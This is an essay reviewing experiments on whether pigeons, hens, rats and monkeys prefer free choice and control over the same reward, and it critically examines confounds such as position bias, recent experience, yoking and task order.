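# Do animals want control? Experiments on free choice, self-controlled events and working for free food

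## What would show that an animal wants control?

Psychologists have long asked whether animals value control over their surroundings for its own sake or only for the food and safety it brings. The question comes from experiments in which an animal can get the same reward in two ways and picks the one that involves more choice or more work. Pigeons peck slightly more to reach a situation in which either of two keys will produce food than to reach one in which only a single key will. Monkeys have picked an icon that let them decide the order of their tasks over an icon that left the order to a computer. Animals of many species work for food while identical food lies free beside them, which psychologists call contrafreeloading. If only the food mattered, the pigeons and monkeys should have no preference, and the contrafreeloading animals should stop working.

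One explanation is that animals have a drive for control, meaning that they want their own actions to determine what happens, in addition to wanting what those actions get them. Some researchers hold that this drive is innate. Others suspect that the animals want something else that happens to come with choosing or working.

The answer matters for proposals to build machines by copying the circuits of mammalian brains. A drive for control built into those circuits might be copied too, while a habit that animals learn from years of finding food would not necessarily be. Engineers can also build in something similar on purpose. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) describes learning programs that earn an internal reward for "empowerment", a mathematical measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes.

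### Three different claims

"Animals want control" can mean that animals prefer to have options. It can also mean that they prefer to produce an outcome themselves, so that a rat would rather end a noise by pressing a lever than have it end by itself at the same moment. Or it can mean that animals fare better when they have control, for example by being calmer or healthier. People who write on the subject easily shift between these meanings, but evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

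In *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, a review of research relevant to animals in human care, Englund and Cronin (2023) define choice as selecting from more than one alternative and control as the ability to produce desired results predictably. They treat choice as a main way of exercising control, which it often is, but an animal can easily have either without the other. A monkey with a single lever that stops a noise has control but no alternatives to choose from. If it had two levers and neither was connected to anything, it could choose between them but would have no control.

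Whether animals like control and whether it benefits them are separate questions, and two findings in the review illustrate the difference. Pigeons, rats and monkeys have all preferred two options to one when the reward was the same, which is evidence about what they like. In another experiment, monkeys that could press a lever to avoid an unpleasant noise had about as much cortisol (a stress hormone) in their blood as monkeys that never heard it, while monkeys with no control over the noise had more. This is evidence about how the monkeys fared, but it doesn't show which arrangement they would have chosen. Animals can benefit from things they don't seek out, such as vaccination, and they seek out many things that do them no good. Englund and Cronin note that most research on control has dealt with starting and stopping events, and that fewer studies have looked directly at how providing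 choice affects welfare.

### Reinforcers, and monkeys that worked for nothing

To find out what an animal wants, psychologists look at what it will work for. A reinforcer is an event that makes a response more frequent when it follows that response. Food does this for a hungry rat, and so does the end of an electric shock. The definition doesn't require pleasure or bodily need, so a choice is a reinforcer if a pigeon pecks more when pecking leads to it. But some events reinforce behaviour only because the animal has experienced them together with another reinforcer, as people value money for what it has bought them. Psychologists call these conditioned or secondary reinforcers. Free choice could easily be one of them, since an animal that has often benefited from having alternatives might come to like them without a separate drive for control.

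The idea that animals are motivated by more than bodily needs goes back to a dispute about drives. As Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) recount in *A History of Human Motivation Theories*, the psychologist Clark Hull traced reinforcement to four such needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. Each need sets up a drive, and whatever reduces the drive strengthens the behaviour that led to it. But animals also did things that this theory did not explain. Rats crossed an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar part of a maze. Rhesus monkeys learned to solve discrimination problems when the only reward was a chance to look around. In 1950 Harry Harlow described monkeys that worked at complex puzzles and often persisted without any reward. He was the first scientist to use the term "intrinsic motivation", which appeared in the title of that report.

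Hull's defenders replied that exploring leads to food often enough to become a secondary reinforcer. Ryan and colleagues find this weak. Animals explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food. Exploring is also slow to die out when nothing comes of it, whereas a secondary reinforcer loses its power unless it keeps being paired with the primary reinforcer. Other researchers added drives for exploration, manipulation and avoiding boredom. Ryan and colleagues object that these additions are ad hoc and that, unlike hunger, the proposed drives don't arise from a shortage in the body's tissues. The same objection would apply to a "drive for control" if researchers offered nothing more than the name.

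In a 1959 paper on competence, the Harvard psychologist Robert White proposed an inborn tendency, which he called effectance motivation, to take satisfaction in producing effects and developing one's capacities. Such activity, he wrote, "satisfies an intrinsic need to deal with the environment". He meant the idea to cover curiosity, play and exploration together, which makes it too broad to isolate a desire for control. A monkey that looks out of a window learns something without changing anything, but one that opens a latch changes something while also learning, handling a new object and getting some exercise. Harlow's experiments are therefore good evidence that monkeys work for more than food but poor evidence about control in particular, because the puzzle doesn't separate the wish to make things happen from curiosity about what will happen.

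### The concurrent-chains procedure

Researchers usually measure an animal's liking for choice with the concurrent-chains procedure, a two-stage test. In *Choosing to Choose*, a thesis on hens, Goldsmith (2013) used a simple version whose timings make a good example.

In the first stage, called the initial link, a hen faces two keys, small discs that register a peck. Each key has its own timer, which runs for an unpredictable interval that averages 30 seconds. The first peck on a key after its timer runs out opens the second stage, the terminal link. Suppose that one initial key leads to a terminal link with two working keys and the other leads to a terminal link with one. In either terminal link, the first peck on a working key after 20 seconds gives the hen three seconds of access to food, and then she returns to the initial link. The terminal link with two working keys is a free choice,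 which means that two or more available responses each produce the reward. The other is a forced choice, which means that only one does. Adding a second key that never produces food would not make it a free choice.

The experimenter measures preference in the initial link alone:

preference for A = responses for A ÷ (responses for A + responses for B)

A hen that pecks 60 times a minute on the key leading to A and 40 times a minute on the key leading to B has a preference of 0.60 for A. A hen with no preference would score 0.50.

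Putting the two situations side by side and counting pecks would not reliably show which one a bird prefers, because the rate of pecking depends on what the schedule rewards, as Catania, de Souza and Ono (2005) explain in *Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen*. If one key rewards fast pecking and the other rewards slow pecking, the bird will peck faster on the first even if it likes the second better. Concurrent chains avoid this problem by measuring preference only in the initial link, where both keys work by the same rule. The timers for both keys also keep running, so a bird that ignored one key would miss the food waiting there. It therefore keeps visiting both, and pecks more on the one it prefers.

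Pigeons prefer free choice only slightly. Catania and colleagues put the preference at typically 0.1 or less, and they work through a case in which a bird gives the left key 0.525 of its pecks when free choice is on the left and 0.475 when it is on the right. Roughly the same shift might appear if one key delivered 52.5 rewards an hour and the other 47.5.

A position bias, which is a preference for responding at one place regardless of what the response earns, can hide an effect of this size. One of their pigeons pecked the left key so heavily that no effect of the terminal links was visible, and it showed a preference for free choice only after long and complicated further training. Experimenters can separate the bias from the preference by swapping the sides and comparing the results. Suppose a bird gives the left key 0.64 of its pecks when A is on the left, and 0.28 when A is on the right.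 The midpoint is 0.46, so the bird slightly favors the right key whatever is there, and A shifts about 0.18 of its pecks toward whichever side A is on. Catania and colleagues made the swap within each session, with circles on the initial keys for one arrangement and plus signs for the other.

### Yoking

Even a carefully run comparison of free choice and forced choice cannot test whether hens care that their own act brings the food, because a hen in the forced-choice terminal link still gets its food by pecking. Controllability, the degree to which an animal's own response changes whether, when or how long an event occurs, is much the same in both links. A clean preference for free choice would still be good evidence that hens like options.

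To show that an animal wants control, experimenters need a yoked control, a comparison condition in which an animal experiences the same events that another animal (or the same animal earlier) produced, but cannot influence them. For example, two rats might be kept in separate boxes, each with a lever and a loudspeaker. When the first rat presses its lever, the noise stops in both boxes, but the second rat's lever does nothing. Both rats hear the same noise for the same number of seconds, so if they differ afterwards, the amount of noise cannot be the reason. With a single rat, the experimenter can let the rat control the noise on Monday, record the result, and play it back on Tuesday with the lever disconnected.

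So far, this experiment tests only how the rats fare. To find out which condition a rat wants, the experimenter has to let it choose between them, for instance by making them the two terminal links of a concurrent chain. But the conditions also differ in predictability, the degree to which an animal can know from a signal when an event will or will not occur, whether or not it can change the event. The rat with the working lever can tell when the noise is going to stop because it is about to press, while its yoked partner can't. A rat may therefore prefer the working lever only because it makes the end of the noise predictable. Turning on a light just before the noise ends in the yoked condition would partly remove this difference.

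### What has to be equal

Catania and colleagues illustrate the problem with a human example. One restaurant serves seafood and meat, and another serves only seafood. A diner who almost always orders seafood may still slightly prefer the first restaurant. The restaurants must be alike in every other way before anyone can conclude that the diner values choice itself, and with a pigeon or a rat there are many other differences to rule out.

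The animal must get the same amount of food with or without a choice. If one option sometimes gives more food than another, an animal with access to both will eat better. Delays must also match, though a difference here can be less obvious. If each of two keys ran on its own random timer averaging 20 seconds, the first to come due would take only about 10 seconds on average, so free choice would bring food sooner. A fixed interval that starts at the same moment for both keys removes that advantage. Effort must match as well, which experimenters can check by counting the responses an animal makes for each reward.

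Variety and information are harder to separate from choice, because adding an option nearly always adds something to look at and something to learn from. *Freedom and knowledge* (Catania, 1975) found that pigeons preferred free to forced choice, and also preferred informative keys. When only one of two keys produced food, the birds preferred a terminal link in which the keys' colours showed which one it was to a link with the same schedules on keys of one colour. The mixture of colours alone did not explain this preference. One of Catania's comparisons, two lit keys against one, changed both the number of keys and the information in them. *Preference for Free Choice Over Forced Choice in Pigeons* (Catania and Sagvolden, 1980) avoided this problem by using four keys on each side. Green keys produced food and red keys never did. Free choice had three green keys and one red, and forced choice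 had one green and three red, so the number of keys, the number of colours and the information were equal. However, the free-choice side still had more green keys, and green was the colour associated with food.

A preference for a particular location can also confound the results in the terminal link, and swapping the initial keys does not fix this. A bird that prefers to peck at the far left, for example, can always do so if the free choice includes that key, while a forced choice may send it elsewhere. It would then peck for free choice to reach its favourite spot. *The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference* (2026) tests this idea in pigeons.

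Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*, list other reasons people might prefer to choose: curiosity, exploration, relief from boredom, the wish to keep options open, and ways of learning that inflate the value of whatever a person has chosen. They also give a way to tell some of these from a desire for control. Someone who chooses in order to find things out should lose interest in choosing once there is nothing left to learn. If the preference holds steady long after the subject knows what reward each option brings, curiosity about the rewards is no longer a good explanation.

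Past experience is the hardest factor to make equal. An animal may favour whichever situation it has seen less of in recent days. Ono (2004), in *Effects of Experience on Preference Between Forced and Free Choice*, tested the effect of recent experience by exposing pigeons to particular combinations of terminal links before measuring which they preferred. Experience over a lifetime can matter too. In the experiment that Catania, de Souza and Ono reported, the pigeons had previously learned nothing in the laboratory except to peck a white key. But they had been eating all their lives, and a dish of grain nearly always gives a pigeon more than one piece to choose from.

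## Do pigeons prefer free choice when the food is equal?

In most of the experiments, pigeons slightly preferred free choice. Goldsmith modelled her work with hens on an experiment with three pigeons that Catania published in 1975. The pigeons faced six keys. The two white keys at the bottom were the initial links, and each led to its own pair of coloured keys above: blue and amber on the left, green and red on the right. In a free choice both keys of the pair lit up, and in a forced choice only one did. The timers, which Goldsmith later copied, ran for 30 seconds on average in the initial links and 20 seconds in the terminal links.

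Catania alternated the free choice between left and right, keeping it on each side for a number of sessions. By Goldsmith's count, the birds' pecking shifted toward the free choice on 20 of 21 moves. Birds with no preference would have shifted toward it about half the time. The preference was unrelated to how many pecks the birds made for each reward, so saving effort doesn't explain it. However, these three pigeons were unusually practised, with 144 pilot sessions before the main experiment.

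### Equal information and equal space

The four-key displays that Catania and Sagvolden used, three green and one red against one green and three red, carried equal information, which a short calculation confirms. The usual unit of information is the bit, which is what one learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose that a bird looks at one of the four keys at random. Before it sees the colour, the chance that the key pays is 3/4 in the free choice and 1/4 in the forced choice. On average, seeing the colour then supplies this much information:

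free choice: −(3/4) × log₂(3/4) − (1/4) × log₂(1/4) = 0.31 + 0.50 = 0.81 bits

forced choice: −(1/4) × log₂(1/4) − (3/4) × log₂(3/4) = 0.50 + 0.31 = 0.81 bits

Both lines contain the same two terms, so the totals match. With only two keys on each side, the totals would differ, because two green keys carry no information when every key gives food, while a green key beside a red one carries one bit.

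The four pigeons consistently preferred the free choice. In the first experiment, the odd-coloured key changed place from one terminal link to the next, and Catania and Sagvolden lengthened the wait for food from 10 seconds to 20 and then 30. The preference grew with the wait in two of the four birds. *Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen* offers a possible reason. If the arrival of a free choice has a small fixed value of its own, it adds to the value of the coming food. Food that is further off is worth less, so the choice makes up more of the total. But the waits only got longer, so the two birds' preference may have grown with practice instead.

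Two keys also give a bird twice as much surface to peck. To see whether this matters, Cerutti and Catania varied the number and size of the keys separately in 1997. The pigeons usually preferred a medium key, which was the standard size, to a small one, but had no consistent preference between medium and large. Most birds preferred one medium key to two small ones. In the 2005 article, Catania, de Souza and Ono cite this work for the claim that the number of keys matters more than their area, whether the keys are large or small. That seems too strong, given the results with small keys. The conclusion is safe enough for keys of the standard size, because birds that don't care about extra area would not choose two keys to get it.

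### An option that the birds never used

*Free-choice preference when one alternative is rarely or never chosen* modelled its experiment on a diner who eats seafood but still prefers a restaurant that also serves meat. Five pigeons first worked, typically for eight to ten weeks, with yellow and red keys that both produced food after the same wait. The experimenters then presented green, yellow and red keys one at a time. Green produced food after 20 seconds, yellow produced it after 40 seconds, and red no longer produced any. This stage took at least three weeks for two of the birds and about sixty sessions for the others. Finally, the experimenters paired green with yellow as the free choice and green with red as the forced choice.

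A pigeon facing green and yellow has no reason to peck yellow, because green produces food first and the terminal link ends with that food. The birds typically pecked yellow at less than 1% of the rate for green, and one bird never pecked yellow or red. All the food in both situations came from green, but all five birds still shifted toward the initial key that led to green and yellow. The shift was small in two birds and did not last in a third.

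The experimenters then removed the yellow key for four of the birds, which left green alone on one side and green with red on the other. The birds' preferences moved back toward their starting levels. Three birds got the yellow key back, and they shifted toward it again. Across all twelve changes of condition, the authors count ten shifts in the expected direction. If shifts in either direction were equally likely, ten or more out of twelve would go in the expected direction about 2% of the time.

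This is evidence for something odder than a liking for variety, since the birds hardly varied what they did. But in the weeks before the test, yellow still produced food and red did not, so yellow may have been a conditioned reinforcer when red no longer was. Catania and his colleagues think this explanation unlikely. If every food-related key added its own value, three such keys should be better than two, but in their experience the preference does not reliably grow with the number of alternatives.

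A second worry is that the main results leave out two further pigeons from pilot versions. Equipment faults had spoiled one bird's early sessions, and the other was the bird with the extreme preference for the left key. The paper defends leaving them out by analogy with biology, where researchers discard dead tissue preparations and report only the working ones. The analogy is reasonable if the aim is to show that pigeons can prefer free choice. It doesn't help establish how many do, because a bird whose results differ from the others' may be insensitive to the procedure or may not care about choice.

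### Six hens, three times

Goldsmith's first experiment repeated Catania's procedure with six hens. The hens had only 14 sessions of training, all with forced choices, before they were given a free choice. Their pecking nonetheless shifted in the expected direction on 38 of the 42 occasions when the free choice changed sides. The shifts were small, averaging between 1% and 7% of each hen's pecks when calculated from the figures in Goldsmith's appendix.

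The food in this experiment was not quite equal. The two timers in the initial links ran independently, so a hen that spent longer on one side also collected more food there, and the extra food could have kept her coming back. In one condition a hen got 59% of her rewards from the left, where the free choice was. So in the second experiment Goldsmith linked the timers. When one ran out, the other paused until the hen had collected the reward. The rewards then split almost evenly between the sides. In the third experiment Goldsmith also shortened the timers from 30 seconds to 10. Other researchers had found that short initial links make preferences between unequal rewards more extreme, and she hoped they would have the same effect on preferences for free choice.

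| Experiment | Initial-link timers | Moves with the expected shift | Average share of pecks shifted toward free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | independent, 30 s | 38 of 42 | 0.030 |
| Second | linked, 30 s | 37 of 42 | 0.024 |
| Third | linked, 10 s | 29 of 42 | 0.015 |

The counts in the table come from the averages in the appendix. In her text, Goldsmith gives counts of 33 for the second experiment and 28 for the third, and she concludes that the later experiments did not reproduce the strength of the original preference. That is true, but the averages support the hypothesis more than her conclusion suggests, because all six hens leaned toward free choice in all three experiments. By chance, about 21 of the 42 shifts would be in the expected direction.

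It isn't clear why the preference shrank. With linked timers, a hen has to keep visiting the forced-choice side or the food stops, and Goldsmith thinks this made the hens divide their pecks more evenly between the two sides. She also suspects that about seven sessions per condition were too few for the hens to adjust to the shorter timers. The same six hens did the experiments in the same order, so free choice may also have gradually lost its appeal. Separating these explanations would require running the schedules in a different order with other birds.

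Goldsmith also concludes that the hens rarely used their choice, because they seldom switched keys within a terminal link. This doesn't quite follow, because a hen could use both keys without switching within a link, by pecking the left key in one link and the right key in the next. Some hens did have strong habits, though. Two mostly pecked the right-hand key of whatever pair was lit, and another favoured yellow on one side and green on the other, wherever those colours appeared.

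### When pigeons avoid the choice

Hayes, Kapust and colleagues (1981), in *Escape from freedom*, found pigeons that strongly preferred the forced choice. The free choice offered a red key, which gave a brief period of food immediately, and a green key, which gave four seconds of food after a delay. The forced choice offered only the green key. In 20 of each session's 50 trials, only one initial key was lit, ten times on each side, so that the bird sampled both situations. In the other 30, the bird could choose either situation. Blackouts between trials offset the differences in waiting time, so taking the immediate food did not make the next trial start sooner.

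When the red key gave food for two seconds, the birds strongly preferred the free choice and always took red. Hayes and colleagues then cut the time in steps to a quarter of a second, which is hardly long enough to eat anything, and the pigeons began to peck green even when red was available. The two situations now brought them the same food after the same delay, but the birds went to the side where green was the only key. A bird that liked having options should have stayed with the free choice or at worst been indifferent.

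The experimenters tested several other explanations. In the first experiment, the red and green keys had fixed places, so the birds might have been choosing a location. In the second, the places varied at random, and the birds still preferred forced choice. When the forced choice moved to the other initial key, the birds followed it. They were not avoiding displays with more than one key, or the red key when it appeared alone. Hayes and colleagues concluded that whether pigeons like a choice depends on the kind of choice.

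In both this experiment and the one with green and yellow keys, the birds had a good option and a worse one, and they nearly always took the good one. Yet the unused yellow key made its side more attractive, while the unused red key made its side less attractive. The yellow key would still have produced a proper meal if a bird had waited for it. The birds had earlier always taken the quick red key, and resisting it may have been unpleasant or difficult. If pigeons value choice for its own sake, they value it so little that one bad option can outweigh it.

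Sakagami and Makise (2000), in *Effects of uncertainty in outcomes on choice between compulsory and free choice*, got a similar result with a risky option in place of a tiny one. In their free choice, one key always produced food and the other produced it half the time. The forced choice had a single key that always produced food, and six of seven pigeons strongly preferred the forced choice. When the experimenters changed that single key so that it was randomly either certain or uncertain, only one bird preferred the forced choice.

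They explain both results by how often each option gives food on average. A bird that pecked the two free-choice keys equally often would get food 75% of the time, compared with 100% in the forced choice. If the single key were certain half the time and uncertain the other half, it would also give food 75% of the time, and the forced choice would have no advantage. But a pigeon that always picked the certain key would get food every time in the free choice too. The explanation therefore requires that the birds either kept trying the uncertain key or judged each situation by all the options on display, including those they didn't take.

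The second version of this idea would explain the pigeons' behavior in *Escape from freedom*, because a quarter of a second of food lowers the average. It would also explain why birds preferred green and yellow to green and red. Catania and Sagvolden's result fits too, since the average is better when three of four keys give food than when only one does. But the idea cannot explain Catania's original experiment, in which pigeons preferred two equally good keys to one. It also predicts that pigeons should clearly prefer green alone to green with red, yet pigeons given that choice showed no sign of disliking the red key.

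### Recent experience

Goldsmith's hens may have tired of free choice, and Ono found that pigeons can come to prefer either free or forced choice if they have gone without it. Before the test, he gave his pigeons one of three kinds of experience: terminal links that all had one key (forced choice), terminal links that all had two keys (free choice), or both kinds over a series of sessions. When he then let the birds choose between forced and free choice, their preferences shifted rapidly toward whichever they had not had recently. After a run of two-key terminal links, therefore, they preferred the single key, the opposite of what a liking for options predicts.

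In a second experiment, each terminal link ended with food only half the time. The same changes appeared, though not right at the start of the test sessions. Ono concluded that recent experience mattered more than the difference between free and forced choice.

This is a serious problem for any experiment that trains birds on one kind of terminal link and then tests them briefly on both. It matters less in Catania's 1975 design, in which the birds met both a free choice and a forced choice in every session, so neither could become unfamiliar. Goldsmith's results with hens provide a partial check, because an attraction to something new should fade as the birds get used to it. In the four conditions of her first experiment that ran for 14 sessions, the average for all 14 differed little from the average for the first seven.

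The green and yellow keys help separate a preference for free choice from a preference for novelty. When the experimenters removed the yellow key, green alone became the display the pigeons had not seen recently. If the pigeons preferred unfamiliar displays, they should have moved toward it, but their preferences fell back instead. The later shift, when yellow returned, is less informative because green and yellow together were then both the free choice and the less familiar display, so either preference could explain it.

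### A favourite place to peck

*The freedom to choose may be an artifact of a preference*, published in the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior* in May 2026, describes the largest of these experiments and one of the least favourable to free choice. Of its eleven pigeons, three significantly preferred the free choice, seven were more or less indifferent, and one preferred the forced choice. The procedure came from an experiment Ono published in 2000. Every terminal link ended with food half the time whatever the bird pecked, so a bird could not learn from the payoffs to favour one side.

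The experiment was meant to test whether pigeons peck for a free choice only to reach a favourite location in the terminal link. Two of the three birds that preferred free choice did strongly prefer one location there.

Two out of three birds is only suggestive, and the seven indifferent birds provide the important comparison. If most of them had equally strong favourite places and still didn't seek out the free choice, then location preferences do not produce the effect. If few of them had such favourites, the explanation looks much better. The third bird needs a different explanation, unless its preference was a fluke, which is quite possible with eleven birds tested separately.

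The seven indifferent birds are not strong evidence against a preference as small as the one in the older work. In Goldsmith's first experiment, hens moved on average about three pecks in a hundred toward the free choice. A statistical test on one bird could easily miss an effect of that size. The pattern appears only when the free choice moves back and forth many times or when researchers combine the results for several birds. The 2026 results do rule out a strong preference for free choice in most pigeons under this procedure.

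Some of the older experiments guard against this explanation better than others. All of them moved the free choice from side to side, but that does not control for a favourite place in the terminal link. Catania's forced-choice key changed place at random in some conditions, and so did Goldsmith's, but this does not solve the problem either. If a bird prefers the right-hand key, the free choice offers it every time and the forced choice only half the time. In the four-key displays with the odd key placed at random, the favourite spot would be green three times out of four in the free choice and once out of four in the forced choice. A favourite colour causes the same problem when the colour of the forced-choice key changes at random.

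Putting the forced-choice key exactly where the bird likes to peck helps test whether location explains the preference. Catania and Sagvolden came close to this in their second experiment, when they kept the odd-coloured key in one place, chosen because the bird had pecked either fast or slowly there. If the odd key is where a bird pecks fastest, the forced choice has its one green key there and the free choice has its one red key there. A bird that cared only about location should then switch to the forced choice. The pigeons still preferred free choice, and the size of the preference did not depend systematically on how fast they pecked in the terminal links. This control is good but incomplete, because the place where a bird pecks fast is not necessarily the place it likes best.

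Goldsmith's two right-pecking hens also make it possible to test whether key location explains the preference for free choice, although she did not set this up as a test. In the last four conditions of her first experiment, the forced-choice key stayed on the left of its pair for two conditions, where these hens usually ignored it, and then on the right for two, where they usually pecked. If location fully explained the preference, it should have vanished in the last two conditions. One hen shifted 0.023 of her pecks toward the free choice when the forced key was on the left and 0.024 when it was on the right. The other went from 0.026 to 0.013. So location made no difference to the first hen and may have accounted for half the second hen's preference, but with such small numbers the second result could also be noise.

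The experiment in which the birds almost never pecked the yellow key best rules out a location preference as the reason they favoured the side with that key. Green was always the middle key of the upper row, in both the free choice and the forced choice, and the birds pecked almost nothing else. They were therefore pecking the same key in the same position for the same food on both sides. But the preference for the side with the yellow key was slight in two of the five birds and temporary in another, and yellow had continued to produce food after red stopped.

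## Do rats and monkeys choose to have a choice?

Five years before Catania published his work with pigeons, Voss and Homzie (1970) ran a simpler test with rats. Their maze had one path that led directly to the end and another that offered a choice of routes. Both paths led to the same outcome, but the rats favoured the one with the choice. Perdue, Evans and colleagues cite this in *Do monkeys choose to choose?* (2014) as early evidence that animals like having a choice, and Munuera and colleagues cite it for the two-stage design they use with people.

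Rats have a habit that could produce this result without any liking for choice. In 1925 the psychologist Edward Tolman noticed that rats in a T-shaped maze, where both arms led to the same goal box, tended not to take the same arm twice running. Suppose that a rat treats Voss and Homzie's maze as three routes, one direct and two through the branching path, and rotates among them. It will enter the branching path on two runs out of three. (A rat that alternated between the two main paths would enter each half the time and show no preference.)

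Exploration could have the same effect, because a branching path gives the rat more maze to explore. But exploration should decline as the rat gets to know the maze, while alternation could continue for as long as the rat remembers its last run.

A fairer test would put two routes on each side. On the forced side, the experimenter would close one route on each run to copy the routes that the same rat took earlier when both were open. The rat would then see as much of the maze and vary its path as much on either side, and the only difference would be whether it chose the route. On its own, a preference for a branching path over a direct one is about as good evidence that rats tend to alternate between routes as that they like having a choice.

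### Macaques and the odds of a reward

Suzuki (1999) tested long-tailed macaques with a concurrent-chains procedure much like the one used with pigeons, and varied the probability that a response would bring a reward. The monkeys preferred the free choice to a terminal link that gave them only the better alternative, and they chose it more often as the number of better alternatives in it went up. Perdue and colleagues contrast these results with those of *Escape from freedom*, in which pigeons went to the side where the better key was the only one.

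Sakagami and Makise suggested that an animal judges a situation by the average of everything on offer. This idea correctly predicts that free choice becomes more attractive as more of its options are good. But it also predicts that a terminal link with only the better alternative will be the most attractive, and this wasn't true of the macaques.

Monkeys may like choice more than pigeons do. Suzuki's monkeys and Sakagami and Makise's pigeons both faced different odds of reward, and the pigeons mostly avoided the free choice. The pigeons in *Escape from freedom* are a poor comparison with the monkeys, because they had to resist a key that gave an immediate reward. Confirming a species difference would require testing both on the same schedules with similar amounts of training.

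### Four tasks in any order

Perdue and colleagues designed their experiments so that choosing would bring no extra food, no extra variety of tasks and no escape from unpopular ones. They tested six capuchins, which are small South American monkeys, and five rhesus monkeys. All eleven already knew how to move a cursor with a joystick to earn banana-flavoured pellets.

The four tasks were to catch a moving circle, find out which of two new pictures was rewarded, match a picture to a sample, and match a picture to a sample that had disappeared up to 12 seconds earlier. Each task lasted four trials, with a pellet for each success, so a monkey could earn up to 16 pellets in a full block of four tasks. The tasks were easy enough that the monkeys nearly always succeeded.

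Every block began with two icons. One, the free choice, opened a menu of all four tasks, which the monkey could do in any order. If the monkey chose the other, the computer set the order and showed one task at a time. The monkey still had to move the cursor to that task's icon to start it, so the two options required similar movements. Either way, the monkey had to finish all four tasks before the next block.

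In some experiments the computer picked the order at random. In others it used a yoked order, which repeated the order that the same monkey had most recently chosen. The monkeys had favourite orders and consistently chose them. Four tasks can be arranged in 24 ways, so a random order matches a monkey's favourite only once in 24 blocks on average, and puts its favourite task first only once in four. A monkey might therefore avoid the random icon because it disliked the resulting order. A yoked order removes that reason, since the monkey gets the order it likes whichever icon it picks.

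The monkeys got their normal daily meals whether they worked or not, and they could stop whenever they liked during sessions of up to 24 hours. Perdue and colleagues point out that this freedom might have been enough for the monkeys, and that any preference for choosing the order was in addition to it.

### Slow learners

At first, no monkey significantly preferred free choice to a yoked order. The monkeys worked through ten pairs of icons, with 50 blocks for each pair. In 20 of those blocks only one icon was available, to make sure that the monkeys sampled both, and in the other 30 they could pick. Five of the monkeys then had about 500 blocks with a single pair, and still none significantly preferred free choice. Perdue and colleagues suspected that the monkeys regarded both icons as start buttons.

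When a random order replaced the yoked one, the monkeys again showed no significant preference in 50 blocks per pair. The rhesus monkeys picked free choice 54.5% of the time and the capuchins 52.5%. But the researchers analysed each monkey's choices separately, which can hide a small tendency that most of them share. Nine of the eleven monkeys leaned toward free choice, one picked both options equally often and one leaned slightly the other way. If the ten monkeys that leaned had been equally likely to lean either way, nine or more would have favoured free choice about 1% of the time. The leaning was about as small as the pigeons' and hens' preferences.

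The monkeys showed clear preferences once they had 500 blocks with the same icons, and these preferences grew stronger with each new pair. Perdue and colleagues later repeated the yoked comparison at the same length, also with three pairs of icons. The percentages below are averages calculated from the monkeys' individual results in the paper.

| Icons | Monkeys preferring free choice to a random order | Free choice picked over random | Monkeys preferring free choice to a yoked order | Free choice picked over yoked |
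|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 7 of 11 | 59% | 1 of 11 | 47% |
| Second pair | 8 of 11 | 63% | 4 of 10 | 53% |
| Third pair | 11 of 11 | 80% | 4 of 10 | 53% |

(When Perdue and colleagues first describe the 500-block test against a random order, they count six monkeys instead of seven. A capuchin named Gabe is missing from that count, although he picked free choice 250 times out of 390, which is far beyond chance.)

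### Why the monkeys avoided a random order

With the third pair of icons, every monkey picked free choice over a random order at least two-thirds of the time. Han, a rhesus monkey, picked free choice 39% of the time with the first pair, 51% with the second and 99% with the third.

This result rules out some of the alternative explanations for the pigeon results. The monkeys were not looking for variety, because the random icon gave them a more varied sequence of tasks than they chose for themselves. Curiosity is also a poor explanation, because their preference for choosing grew over some 1,500 blocks, as they had less and less left to learn.

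But we would expect the same result if the monkeys wanted their favourite order and had no interest in choosing as such. One reason to care about the order is that it affects when the pellets arrive. Suppose a monkey needs 20 seconds to earn four pellets on its quickest task and 60 seconds on each of the other three. It will finish in 200 seconds whatever the order. If the quick task comes first, the four sets of pellets arrive after 20, 80, 140 and 200 seconds, an average wait of 110 seconds. If the quick task is equally likely to come first, second, third or last, the average wait is 125 seconds. Free choice would then bring the same food sooner. The pigeon experiments solved this problem by using fixed intervals.

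Perdue and colleagues concede that pellets arriving earlier may partly explain the preference. But they note that with the third pair of icons, the preference appeared within the first 40 test blocks, before the monkeys could have had much experience of such subtle differences in timing. They compare this to a "learning set", Harlow's term for the way monkeys that have solved many problems of one kind solve new ones faster, and suggest that these monkeys had acquired something like a concept of choice.

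This is not a strong argument, because a monkey could equally well form a learning set about the order. After a thousand blocks with earlier icons, it may have learned that a menu of four tasks means doing the favourite task first. It would then need to see only a few times where a new icon led before preferring it, and it saw this five times for each new icon before the first test.

### When the computer copied the monkey's order

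The monkeys' average preference for the menu fell from 80% with the last random icons to 47% with the first yoked ones. The menu looked and worked the same as before, and the other icon still led to one task at a time. If the monkeys had valued the menu itself, their preference should have survived the change from a random order to a yoked one. New icons alone can't explain the drop, since the monkeys had just shown that they could work out a new pair quickly. Their apparent preference for choice was therefore probably mostly a preference for a particular order.

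The remaining evidence is weak and uneven. With the second pair of yoked icons, two of the five rhesus monkeys and two of the five remaining capuchins preferred free choice. With the third pair, four of the five rhesus monkeys did, but none of the capuchins did. On average, the rhesus monkeys picked free choice 58% of the time and the capuchins 48%.

Perdue and colleagues write that no monkey ever preferred the yoked icon, but their figures contradict this. They used a one-sided test, which can detect a preference for free choice but not a preference against it. With the first yoked icons, two capuchins, Logan and Nala, picked free choice only 23% and 37% of the time. Over 480 blocks, percentages this low are very unlikely to arise by chance. A two-sided test applied to all 31 results in the later yoked experiment gives eight significant preferences for free choice and four against it.

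Some of these preferences may have had nothing to do with choice. Each pair of icons stood for the same two arrangements throughout its 500 blocks, so a monkey that liked one picture, or fell into a habit of picking it, would appear to prefer whatever it led to. Logan's 23% shows how large such an effect could be, unless Logan preferred to let the computer decide. Avoiding a decision has some appeal if the result is the same, because a monkey shown a single icon doesn't have to look over a menu and pick from it.

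The late preference among the rhesus monkeys is harder to dismiss. Only one rhesus monkey preferred free choice with the first yoked icons, but four did by the end. A preference left over from the earlier experiment, in which the computer's order really was worse, should have been strongest at first and then faded. So it is quite possible that some rhesus monkeys came to value choosing the order themselves, after roughly 4,000 blocks of practice in all.

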